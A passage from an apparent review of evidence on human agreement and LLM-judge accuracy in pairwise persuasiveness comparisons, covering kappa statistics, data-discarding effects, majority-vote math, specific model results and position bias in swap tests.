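A simple cue that all judges notice can raise agreement too. Toledo and colleagues found that the longer argument won in 76% of Habernal and Gurevych's cleaned pairs, but in 55% of their own, which they had limited to arguments of similar length. Workers who like arguments with more information will often agree when one argument is longer, even if they'd disagree about two of equal length.

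Agreement also depends on the subject. In *PVP* (2025), a dataset of images made to persuade people of short messages, people rated how persuasive each image was. Agreement was relatively high for "Do not swim in deep water" and low for "Save on food expenses". *PVP* attributes this to people sharing instincts about safety but differing in their personal values. Agreement on contested political questions is probably nearer the low end.

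Depending on how the question is worded, judges with different tastes can still agree. Pauli and colleagues told judges to look for an attempt to persuade, whether or not it worked on them. Tom may dislike emotional appeals and still see that Text B contains more of them. Toledo and colleagues asked what most people would prefer, so two judges with opposite tastes can agree if they have the same idea of the public. Judges asked which text convinced them personally have no such shared standard. None of these studies asked people different questions about the same pairs, so they don't show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the wording.

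Some of the difference in agreement comes from the choice of judges. Pauli and colleagues recruited native English speakers with a degree in the arts or humanities. Only 18 people made the final judgments, and one of them completed 24 of the roughly 30 batches. A small group with similar training will tend to agree more than the general public, and its agreement is weaker evidence of how the public would choose. The alpha of 0.61 also counts judges as partly agreeing when they pick the same text but differ on how much more persuasive it is, whereas the kappas of 0.42 and 0.52 only measure whether judges picked the same text.

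### What discarding does to agreement

Nearly all of these studies removed some judges or some pairs, and both practices can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose seven judges each toss a coin for every pair, and the researcher keeps only the pairs on which at least five of them agree. This removes 55% of the pairs, and on the rest, two judges picked at random agree 59% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.17. The human judges in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had a lower kappa, 0.12.

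*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports agreement at three stages of processing the *PVP* ratings of images. On the original ratings from 0 to 10, alpha was 0.151. It rose to 0.292 when the researchers converted each person's ratings into votes of "persuasive" or "unpersuasive", allowing for how that person used the scale. It rose to 0.500 when they then kept only the items on which at least 75% of the votes agreed. The adjustment for scale use plausibly removed real noise, but the last increase came from selecting items for agreement, so it is not evidence of agreement above 0.292.

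The kappas of Toledo and colleagues and of Breum and colleagues don't have this problem, because both teams measured agreement before dropping any contested pairs. But Toledo and colleagues had chosen pairs in which one argument was likely to win. They used separate yes-or-no judgments to score each argument between 0 and 1, and paired only arguments whose scores differed by at least 0.2. They also removed workers whose average kappa with the others was below 0.15. Pauli and colleagues likewise replaced the answers of any worker whose kappa with another worker on the same batch was 0.2 or lower. Because of this rule and a separate attention check, they had 15.9% of the annotations redone.

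Such rules remove careless workers, but they also remove careful people with unusual taste, because the two look the same in an agreement matrix. Checks with an obvious answer are safer because they don't penalise unusual opinions about the real pairs. Breum and colleagues, for example, added pairs in which one argument was plainly weak or invalid and dropped anyone who got more than a quarter of them wrong.

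Breum and colleagues ranked strategies using only the pairs on which at least eight of the ten judges agreed. Varying this threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the ranking, although arguments that expressed trust moved up and arguments with no assigned strategy moved down. Dropping contested pairs was fairly harmless there because the aim was to rank broad strategies. But contested pairs matter most in a study of which of two good arguments people prefer, and a dataset without them can make judging look easier than it is.

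### How a weak agreement becomes a usable majority

Low agreement between individuals can still give a fairly dependable group answer. Suppose that in every pair one text is the favourite and each judge picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other text, so the chance that they agree is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

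With 56% agreement, 2A − 1 is 0.12 and its square root is about 0.35, so p is about 0.67, meaning each judge picks the favourite about two times in three. In a panel of seven, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven judges pick the favourite are 25%, 31%, 21% and 6%. The majority therefore picks the favourite about 84% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement, including the 0.19 from *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), where crowdworkers compared excerpts from debates. Kappa is 2A − 1 because the two answers are equally common in the model.

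| Kappa | Two judges agree | One judge picks the favourite | Majority of 3 does | Majority of 7 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 56% | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| 0.19 | 59% | 72% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.42 | 71% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.52 | 76% | 86% | 95% | 99% |

At the lowest level, fifteen judges would raise the figure to about 92%.

These percentages hold only if the judges are independent, random members of the population whose preference the researcher wants to know. If all seven are literature graduates, the majority's choice will estimate what literature graduates prefer. The "right" answer here is only the text that most people would pick.

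The assumption most likely to fail is that p is the same for every pair. If everybody agreed on 12% of the pairs and people were evenly divided on the other 88%, two judges would still agree 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56). But most of the pairs would have no favourite for even a larger panel to find. If a second panel of seven judged the same pairs, its majority would match the first panel's only 56% of the time, compared with about 73% if p were 0.67 for every pair. For a given level of agreement, accuracy is highest when p is the same for every pair, so 84% is a ceiling for a panel of seven independent judges.

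Gretz and colleagues' checks suggest that p varies between pairs. In their panels of seven, a pair failed the 70% rule if the vote was four to three. Random voting would produce that split on 55% of pairs. Among pairs chosen because two scoring methods disagreed about the winner, 27% failed, which corresponds to a p of about 0.73 if p is the same for all of these pairs. Among pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.75, only 3% failed, which corresponds to a p of about 0.89. The 600 workers were selected because they had agreed well with others on earlier tasks, so a sample of the general public might agree less.

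A researcher who only wants a ranking may not need several judges for each pair. Gienapp and colleagues tested this on 20 sets of 32 arguments from Habernal and Gurevych's data. Each set has 496 possible pairs and five judgments on each pair, or 2,480 judgments in all. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the judgments and then to various subsets, and correlated the scores from each subset with those from all the judgments. With one judgment on every pair, the correlation was 0.95. With five judgments each on a much smaller selection of pairs, 464 judgments in all, it was 0.88. With one judgment each on about a third of the pairs, 176 in all, it was 0.82.

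These results support spreading a fixed budget over many pairs, where the errors of individual judgments partly cancel. The correlations are somewhat inflated, because the full ranking includes the subsets' judgments. With only one judgment per pair, the researcher also can't tell whether people disagree about a pair or one worker got it wrong, and can't compare an LLM judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with one another.

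### Whether people compare more reliably than they rate

Researchers often choose pairwise comparison because they expect people to agree more on comparisons than on ratings. Toledo and colleagues' results seem to strongly support this, because they used both methods on the same collection of arguments. The average kappa was 0.42 for comparisons and 0.10 for yes-or-no judgments of single arguments.

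But the two tasks differed in several ways that favoured comparison. Each pair had a likely winner, whereas many of the single arguments were of middling quality. Workers comparing arguments were asked which one most people would prefer, while those judging single arguments were asked whether they would recommend the argument to a friend. Quality control was also stricter for comparisons. The researchers tested workers on pairs with a clear winner and alerted them to wrong answers, so the workers learned what the researchers expected. In the single-argument task, the test questions only asked which side the argument took. The researchers also removed workers who disagreed with the others about quality, but only in the comparison task.

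Toledo and colleagues also measured how well each method reproduced its own results. Crowdworkers judged 500 of the pairs again a few months later, and the share of votes for each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, the researchers split the existing answers into two halves, and the scores from the halves correlated at 0.53. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, partly because the pairs had about 16 judgments each time, while each half had as few as seven. Adjusting to 16 judgments with the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of judgments, raises 0.53 to about 0.7. The 500 pairs also came from the part of the data in which at least 70% of workers had agreed on the winner, and that selection could easily explain the remaining gap.

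Direct comparisons and single judgments mostly pick the same winners. In 75% of the pairs, the argument that won the direct comparison also had the higher score from single judgments, and this rose to 84.3% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. Gretz and colleagues found a similar pattern with a scoring method that gives more weight to reliable workers. The higher-scoring argument won 66% of the direct comparisons when the scores differed by 0.25 or less, 90% when they differed by 0.5 to 0.75, and all of them when they differed by more than 0.75, though under 1% of possible pairs differed by that much.

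Expert ratings of arguments make the advantage of comparison look less certain. Gienapp and colleagues cite the low reliability of ratings as a reason to prefer comparisons. One of their examples is a 2017 study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, in which three experts rated 320 arguments from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality, with alphas from 0.26 to 0.51. Those figures are low, but they overlap with the 0.42 and 0.52 for comparisons and are well above the 0.12 and 0.19. The studies used different texts, judges and questions, so ratings may still be less reliable, but a low alpha for ratings is a weak argument for comparison until someone collects both on the same items.

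The best-controlled evidence comes from tasks other than persuasion. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the same experts both compared and rated the same paintings. Comparison had an advantage over rating in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. If that pattern holds for arguments, comparison should help more with persuasiveness than with most qualities. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which would favour comparison, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Zhao and colleagues also cite a machine translation study by Song and colleagues, in which people agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

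Evidence from education is more mixed. Benton and Gallacher built artificial comparisons from ordinary marks, and these worked about as well as real ones. If the same is true of arguments, much of the advantage of pairwise comparison comes from removing differences in how judges use the scale. The image-persuasion data support this. Alpha almost doubled, from 0.151 to 0.292, when the researchers adjusted for each person's use of the scale, before discarding any data and without using comparisons.

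People probably agree somewhat more when they compare persuasive texts than when they rate them, but the size of the advantage is unknown, and the gap between 0.42 and 0.10 almost certainly overstates it. Toledo and colleagues suggest rating every argument and then directly comparing only pairs with similar scores. Ratings are least informative for those pairs, but judges are also most divided on them. Getting a majority to pick the better-liked text 84% of the time takes about 100 judges if 55% of people prefer it, compared with seven if 67% do.

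## How closely LLM judges match people's choices

LLM judges pick the text that people find more persuasive more often than chance, and in one study an LLM did so slightly more often than a typical person. Published match rates run from 53% to 86%, but much of that spread comes from differences in the human answers used for comparison. Some studies compare the model with the majority choice among dozens of people, and others with the choice of a single crowdworker. Some count ties, and some drop the pairs on which people disagreed.

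### Matching a person and matching a majority

Suppose 67 people in 100 prefer Text B to Text A. An LLM judge that picks B matches the majority 100% of the time, but matches a randomly chosen person only 67% of the time. A researcher could truthfully report the judge's agreement with people as either 100% or 67%.

The two figures are linked. Let p be the chance that a person picks the favourite in a pair, as before, and let r be the chance that the LLM picks it. The LLM agrees with a randomly chosen person if both pick the favourite or both pick the other text, so the chance that they agree is

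a = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = ½ + (r − ½)(2p − 1)

Here r is how often the LLM agrees with the majority of a large group, and a is how often it agrees with one person. If p is 0.67, then 2p − 1 is 0.34, so each percentage point that the LLM gains against the majority adds only about a third of a point against an individual. The formula assumes that p is the same for every pair and that the LLM is no more likely to disagree with the majority on close pairs than on clear ones. Neither assumption is quite true, so the formula converts one figure into the other only roughly.

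### GPT-5-mini and the plastics arguments

The validation study in *STATe-of-Thoughts* shows why the conversion matters. The paper used LLM judges to score thousands of machine-written arguments, and the study tested whether those scores reflected human preferences. It used 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, all written by the open model Qwen3-30B. The researchers recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and asked each to choose between the two arguments in ten of the pairs, with no ties allowed. This gave 2,880 choices, or about 58 per pair. The LLM judge was GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

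GPT-5-mini picked the same argument as the human majority in 72.0% of pairs. Two people made the same choice 56.0% of the time. The first figure measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement with one other person, so the 16-point gap does not show that the LLM outperformed people.

The LLM's match rate can be compared with how often a typical participant matches the majority. Since people agree with one another 56% of the time, the calculation in the previous section implies that a typical participant matches the majority in at most about 67% of pairs, ignoring sampling error. The rate is at least 56%, because people match the majority at least as often as they match one another. The LLM's lead over a typical participant is therefore between 5 and 16 points.

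The conversion can also estimate how often a judge agrees with one person from how often it picks the favourite. If GPT-5-mini picks the favourite 72% of the time and p is 0.67, it agrees with a randomly chosen person about 58% of the time, while two people agree with each other 56% of the time. If all its misses fell on pairs where people were evenly split, its agreement would be about 65%. On this evidence, GPT-5-mini predicts an individual's choice about as well as another person does, and perhaps a little better.

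Even that is uncertain because the test had only 50 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for 72% (36 of 50) runs from about 58% to 83%, which includes the 67% a typical person might reach.

At least some of the closer pairs probably had a real favourite, which both the LLM and the majority picked. If the 56% agreement came from a few unanimous pairs and an even split on all the others, no judge could expect to match the majority on more than 56% of pairs, and a score of 36 out of 50 or better would occur only about 1% of the time. The paper also reports that the LLM's choices correlated significantly with the share of people who preferred each argument.

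### What the leave-one-out test measures

*STATe-of-Thoughts* supports the comparison with a leave-one-out test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators. The test leaves out each participant in turn and compares how well that person's choices and the LLM's choices match those of the remaining participants. The LLM did at least as well as the excluded person 84.1% of the time.

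Draws count in the LLM's favour, and they are common because there are only two possible answers. If Maria and the LLM both pick Text B, for example, they match the other participants equally well. When each pair is scored separately, the LLM loses only if it picks the less popular text and Maria picks the more popular one.

Suppose 67% of people prefer the same text in every pair. Four kinds of judge would then get these results:

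| Judge | Picks the less popular text | Loses to the excluded person | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Another randomly chosen person | 33% | 22% | 0.78 |
| LLM that matches the majority 72% of the time | 28% | 19% | 0.81 |
| Judge that always picks the favourite | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The reported 0.841 is close to the 0.81 we would expect from the 72% alone, so the test adds little independent evidence. It does show that the comparison is reasonable, and GPT-5-mini looks at least as good as one more participant. But random guessing would have scored about 0.66, so 0.841 doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini outperformed 84% of people.

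The researchers compared only one LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, with people, and only on one side of one topic, plastics, although they used three LLM judges and five topics elsewhere in the paper. They limit their conclusion in the same way. People have no strong personal stake in most arguments against plastic bags, and an LLM could do worse on a subject where opinions depend on income or religion.

### Twelve open models and three qualities

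Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) ran a much larger test in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They gave all 13,952 pairs in the dataset that Gienapp and colleagues collected to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 7 billion and 104 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each pair, the model had to choose which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, and it could answer only A, B or Tie. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and compared the resulting rankings with the human ones.

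The paper's question about rhetoric is the closest to persuasiveness, and it covers credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable style and good arrangement. The best judge was Llama-70B, a model from Meta, with three worked examples in its prompt.

| Quality | Same answer as the crowdworker | Reported kappa | Pearson correlation of scores | Kendall correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
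| Logical | 53.0% | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.329 |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.318 |

The correlations, averaged over the three qualities, range from 0.327 (Kendall) to 0.477 (Spearman). A Kendall correlation of 0.333 means that the two rankings put a pair of arguments in the same order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

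The kappa of 0.493 is misleading. By the standard formula, a judge that answers at random or always answers A should get a kappa of about 0, but on the rhetorical question the paper reports 0.281 for random answers and 0.414 for always answering A. The researchers must have calculated kappa in some other way, and on their scale Llama-70B does only slightly better than always answering A. The standard formula, applied to the paper's own counts of each answer, gives about 0.20 for the rhetorical question and 0.19 for the other two. The raw percentages may also be a few points high, since random answers should match one label in three and the paper reports 35.7%.

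The paper describes two of the weaker models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, as reaching moderate agreement with people, even though their rankings were almost unrelated to the human ones. Both models mostly answered B. Because people also chose B in about 40% of pairs, this gave the models a respectable match rate, but that rate doesn't show whether they could tell which arguments were better. Their reported kappas, 0.33 to 0.40, were lower than a judge that always answers A would get.

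The near-identical results for the three qualities could mean that the qualities are equally hard to judge, as the paper suggests, or that the models may have judged how good each argument was overall. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other two qualities when judging one. If the crowdworkers also judged overall quality, the rhetorical result would not be evidence about persuasiveness specifically.

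### One crowdworker as the right answer

Only one person judged each pair in this dataset, so Llama-70B had to match an individual's answer rather than a majority's. That limits how well any judge can do. For example, if Tom judged the pair of texts on free buses and chose A because he dislikes emotional appeals, a judge that answered B would be marked wrong, even if 80 people in 100 would have chosen B.

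Ties lower the limit further. The crowdworkers called 17.6% of the pairs a tie on the rhetorical question, while Llama-70B with examples called only 0.6% a tie. It therefore missed almost all the ties, and its score could be at most about 83%. When the crowdworker picked an argument, Llama-70B picked the same one about 64% of the time.

How good 64% is depends on how much crowdworkers would have agreed with one another, which nobody knows. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the chance that the LLM picks the favourite:

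r = ½ + (a − ½) / √κ

Here κ is the kappa between people, and a is 0.64. The table uses three levels of human agreement from other studies.

| Kappa between people | One person picks the favourite | LLM picks the favourite, if it matches one person 64% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.19 | 72% | 82% |
| 0.42 | 82% | 72% |

Llama-70B would be an excellent predictor of the majority if the crowdworkers agreed as little as the participants in the plastics study, but worse than a typical crowdworker if they agreed as much as those in Toledo and colleagues' study. We can't tell which from the data, though a second judgment on even a few hundred of the pairs would have mostly settled this. The 64% may also be a little high, for the same reason as the other percentages, and correcting it would lower all the figures in the last column.

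The rankings suffer less from this problem because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so the errors of single workers partly cancel. But an unreliable human ranking still limits the correlation any judge can reach, to the square root of the ranking's reliability. With the reliability of 0.87 from Walland and Benton's essay trial, the limit would be 0.93. Rankings of arguments are probably noisier, but even a reliability of 0.5 would put the limit at about 0.71, well above the 0.48 that Llama-70B achieved. Noise in the human answers therefore explains part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

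### Giving the same answer every time

Ocampo and colleagues also asked each model to judge every pair three times. They describe the answers as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure counts only pairs that received all three possible answers (A, B and Tie). The 7.75% came from Mistral-22B with examples in its prompt, which gave the same answer all three times on only 35% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha between its runs was 0.16, close to chance agreement.

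Most of the other models were far more consistent. Llama-70B with examples gave identical answers in all three runs on all 13,952 pairs, and so did several of the smallest models. This is surprising because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, to 1, and answers to close pairs usually vary at that setting. The models may have been almost certain of every answer, or the runs may have used the same random seed and so repeated the same choices. If they shared a seed, the test would be little evidence of stability.

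A judge can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Olmo2-7B never changed an answer, yet its ranking had a correlation of around zero with the human ranking. Taking a majority vote over three runs, as Ocampo and colleagues did, reduces random variation but can't remove a bias that appears in every run.

Agreement between models can also be mistaken for agreement with people. The scores from Llama-70B correlated at 0.83 with those from Qwen2.5-72B, which comes from a different company, but each model's scores correlated at only about 0.47 with the human scores. The paper suggests that different models may capture complementary aspects of quality and that combining them could help. The results for the best two models give little reason to expect this, because judges that already agree with each other have few errors that cancel out. Part of the gap comes from noise in the human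 answers, which doesn't affect a comparison between two models. But even if the human scores had a reliability of 0.5, the two models would be closer to each other than to people.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* could predict LLM judges' scores for new arguments from the order in which each argument used particular themes and structures, for all three judges and all five topics. The paper also cautions that the method would work with any consistent set of preferences, including one that people did not share.

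### Emotion and convincingness in English and German

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) tested whether LLM judges react to emotional language as people do. It used 250 pairs of arguments, 150 in English and 100 in German, from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and an earlier study. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the more emotional argument to be calmer and the other to be more emotional, while keeping the content. This gave four pairs for each original, 1,000 in all. Five people judged every pair and could call the two arguments equally convincing.

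The researchers asked 11 LLMs the same question five times each and took each model's majority answer. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three possible answers (the first argument, the second or equal). The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when people chose it. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.33.

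| Model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.486 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.417 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.416 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.398 | 0.357 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 | 0.274 |

The best model was clearly better than guessing, and the weakest was no better than guessing. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the model's best result from three prompts, chosen after testing.

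The test was harsh in how it handled disagreement. The researchers recorded a pair as "equal" when no answer had the support of at least three of the five people, which happened on about 22% of pairs. For example, two people might prefer the first argument, two the second, and one neither. Calling that a tie is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that all five found the arguments equally good, and a model that picks either side is marked wrong. These errors matter more under macro F1, because "equal" counts for a third of the score however rarely it occurs.

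A majority among five people is also weak evidence of what most people would choose. If five people chose at random among three options, at least three would agree on 63% of pairs. In the study, at least three agreed on 78% of pairs, and all five agreed on 10%, compared with about 1% by chance. People were clearly not choosing at random, but many of the answers the models had to match could have been different with another five people.

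The LLMs looked much closer to people on average than on individual pairs. When the emotional intensity changed, people's choices stayed the same in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the LLMs' choices stayed the same in 48% to 68%. When emotion did affect the choice, it made an argument more convincing more often than less convincing, both for people overall and for nearly all the models. But the best scores for predicting the effect of emotion on each particular pair were only 0.415 in English and 0.447 in German. Researchers may therefore be able to use such a judge to find out whether emotional arguments tend to win, but they should be more cautious about using it to predict which of two particular speeches people will prefer.

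### Clear pairs and close pairs

The highest match rate comes from *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes persuasive language with 55 simple features, such as the use of statistics, causal connectives and polite phrases. The paper compares a statistical model that uses these features with GPT-4o, which judged the texts with a minimal prompt and no examples.

GPT-4o picked the argument that people had found more convincing in 85.5% of Habernal and Gurevych's cleaned pairs and in 65.0% of 14,003 pairs from IBM Research. The model built from the 55 features did so in 77.5% and 59.0%, respectively.

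GPT-4o did 20 points worse on the second dataset with much the same task, and the gap is due more to the pairs than to GPT-4o. Habernal and Gurevych had removed their unclear pairs. The IBM pairs seem to be the collection of Toledo and colleagues, whose size they match, although Gong and colleagues credit the follow-up by Gretz and colleagues. Always picking the longer argument would be right on 76% of the Habernal and Gurevych pairs but only 55% of the IBM pairs. GPT-4o beat this rule by about 10 points on both datasets, so by that measure it did equally well on the two. The statistical model with 55 features barely improved on the length rule for the Habernal and Gurevych pairs.

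An LLM judge's score means little until we know how often people would have reached it. The IBM result also looks worse by this comparison. Given the kappa of 0.42 between the workers, a typical worker would match the majority in 71% to 82% of pairs, and GPT-4o matched it in 65%. In the plastics study, 72% was better than a typical person could expect, because people there hardly agreed.

| Test | Judge | Human answer to match | LLM's match | Typical person's match |
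|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | GPT-5-mini | Majority of about 58 people | 72% | 56–67% |
| Gong and colleagues, IBM pairs | GPT-4o | Majority of 15 to 17 people | 65% | 71–82% |
| Gong and colleagues, Habernal and Gurevych pairs | GPT-4o | Most probable answer from five people, unclear pairs removed | 85.5% | Not known |
| Ocampo and colleagues, rhetorical quality | Llama-70B | One person's answer, ties included | 53% | Not known |

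GPT-4o may have fallen short on the IBM pairs partly because the workers had received feedback on clear cases and it had not. The order of the arguments may also have affected its choices. It picked the winning argument only half the time when that argument was labelled A, but much more often when it was labelled B.

Another doubt is that models could have seen the answers in public datasets during training. The Habernal and Gurevych answers have been available since 2016 and those of Gienapp and colleagues since 2020. Ocampo and colleagues note that among their 12 models, only the Olmo family fully discloses its training data. This is less of a concern for the plastics study because its arguments and human judgments were new.

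### Model size and prompts

Larger models usually match people better, but the differences are uneven. The table shows some of the models Ocampo and colleagues tested. Each figure is the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and human scores, averaged over the three qualities.

| Model | Parameters | Question only | With three examples | With a list of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 70 billion | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
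| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Command-R-104B | 104 billion | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Olmo2-32B | 32 billion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Command-R-7B | 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Olmo2-7B | 7 billion | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

The largest model came third, and the smallest Command-R did almost as well as one 15 times its size. But within the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, the bigger version was clearly better. Chen and Eger also found that larger models generally did better, except that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 slightly outscored the 7-billion one in English.

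The prompt mattered a lot for the small models but little for the largest ones. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "Tie" on 55% of the rhetorical pairs when the prompt contained only the question. With three examples added, it rarely answered "Tie" but picked argument A 85% of the time. The examples taught it to pick an argument, but apparently not how to tell which was better. Ocampo and colleagues chose the examples using human scores for the same topic, which a researcher starting from scratch would not have. In one example, people had ranked the first argument far above the second, and in another, far below it.

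Ocampo and colleagues describe the prompt with criteria as chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means that a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Here the model could reply only with A, B or Tie, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. Listing criteria such as credibility and clarity did not reliably help, but the experiment didn't test whether writing out reasoning would.

A sample answer in the prompt can influence an LLM judge. Two of Chen and Eger's three prompts included one. The first sample praised one argument for its statistics and criticised the other for a logical fallacy. The second said that an argument was convincing because it evoked empathy. Most models gave similar results with all three prompts, but GPT-3.5-turbo and the smallest Qwen model more often found that emotion made an argument less convincing when the prompt mentioned a fallacy. Chen and Eger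 suspect that the example led these models to treat emotion itself as a fallacy.

### Older tests and newer models

Earlier tests are mainly of historical interest because their models have long been replaced. Ocampo and colleagues describe the results up to 2024 as mixed. One group found that GPT-3 and PaLM-2, a Google model, could assess some aspects of argument quality, while another found that GPT-3.5 ranked arguments less well than smaller models trained for the task. In 2024, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined how well LLMs recognise convincing arguments, and Elaraby, Litman and colleagues studied the reasons LLMs give for choosing between two arguments.

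The match rates above may understate what current models can do, because the newest judge tested is GPT-5-mini, from 2025, and none of the tests compares a flagship model released in 2026 with people. The trend with model size suggests some improvement, but how much is possible depends on how often people agree with each other. On the IBM pairs, people agree fairly well and GPT-4o did worse than a typical worker, so there is plenty of room for improvement. On the plastics pairs, even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with any one person only about 67% of the time.

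## Errors that side-by-side judging introduces

An LLM judge can pick a text because it comes first in the prompt, because it is longer or sounds more confident, or because it resembles the judge's own writing. People make some of the same errors, but the errors are easier to measure in an LLM because a researcher can show it the same pair in the opposite order without the first judgment affecting the second.

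### Running each pair in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a text because of its place in the prompt. Researchers measure it with a swap test, in which the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. A judge that responds only to the texts will pick the same winner both times.

Suppose a charity has rewritten 100 leaflets, and an LLM judge compares each new leaflet with its old version in both orders. In 70 pairs it picks the same leaflet both times, the new one in 40 and the old one in 30. In 20 pairs it picks whichever leaflet comes first, and in the other 10 it picks whichever comes second.

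| Method | New wins | Old wins | Ties | New leaflets' share, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, new leaflet always first | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| One order, old leaflet always first | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Both orders, contradictions count as ties | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55% |
| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 40 | 30 | 0 | 57% |

A researcher who always put the new leaflet first would report a lead of about 70 Elo points. With the old leaflet first, the lead would disappear. Choosing the order at random for each pair would give 55 to 45 for the new leaflet on average and need half as many judgments as running both orders, but it wouldn't show that 30 of the 100 results depend on the order.

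The judge contradicts itself in 30 of the 100 pairs when the order is swapped, picking the first slot both times in 20 of them and the second slot both times in 10. Overall, it picks the first slot in 110 of its 200 answers, or 55%. The contradiction rate alone doesn't show a preference for the first slot, because a judge that split those 30 pairs 15 to 15 would contradict itself just as often. Some contradictions are also random variation between runs. If all 30 were, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, so this test is only weak evidence that the judge prefers the first slot.

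Repeating a comparison in the same order shows how much of a judge's inconsistency is random. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that evaluate edited images, found that one judge, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict in 60.9% of pairs when the order changed and in 10.5% when it didn't. Most of its reversals therefore came from the order.

### How large position bias is

The 30% in the leaflet example is realistic. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight LLM judges compared chatbot answers that contain advertising, and their verdicts failed to match after a swap 31.4% of the time on average. The rate for the most consistent judge was 24.4%. Of these tests, this one is the closest to judging persuasion.

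Small models can be much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order of each pair. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent in 25.3% of pairs, Qwen-3-4B in 44.4% and Llama3-8B in 76.2%. A judge choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would be inconsistent about 67% of the time, so Llama3-8B must have had a strong preference for one position.

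Some judges favour the text in the first slot, and others favour the text in the second. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had LLMs compare chatbot answers on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour the first slot. If q is the judge's preference for a text and b is its preference for the first slot, the verdict is q + b when the text comes first and −q + b when it comes second. So b is half the sum of the two verdicts, and q is half their difference. For example, if the verdict is +2 when the text comes first and 0 when it comes second, both q and b are 1.

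Over 500 comparisons per judge, the position bias b averaged −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which leaned towards the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which leaned towards the first. When comparing a text with itself, Nemotron called a tie only 42.3% of the time, while DeepSeek and Qwen did so 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. A judge can therefore correctly call identical texts a tie and still have a position bias when the texts differ.

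Position bias can also decide a whole ranking. Gondara and colleagues ran one tournament that showed each pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. In groups of four answers, Nemotron ranked the first-listed answer top 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek ranked the last-listed answer top 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%.

### What to do with contradictory answers

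Counting contradictions as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, prevents a consistent bias from favouring one side. But it doesn't settle which text is better in those cases, and it leaves fewer decisive comparisons. In the leaflet example, the researcher gets 70 winners from 200 judgments.

This loss may not matter much when ranking many texts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that the pairs behind most inconsistency are often the least important for recovering the ranking, because the two texts are close in quality. The loss matters more when a researcher is choosing between two good versions of one appeal, because such versions are nearly always close in quality.

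Dropping contradictory pairs also makes a judge look better than it is. If the 30 contradictory pairs are mostly close ones, the remaining 70 are easier, and the judge will agree with people more often on those 70 than on all 100. Dropping pairs on which people disagree inflates agreement in the same way.

### Length and style

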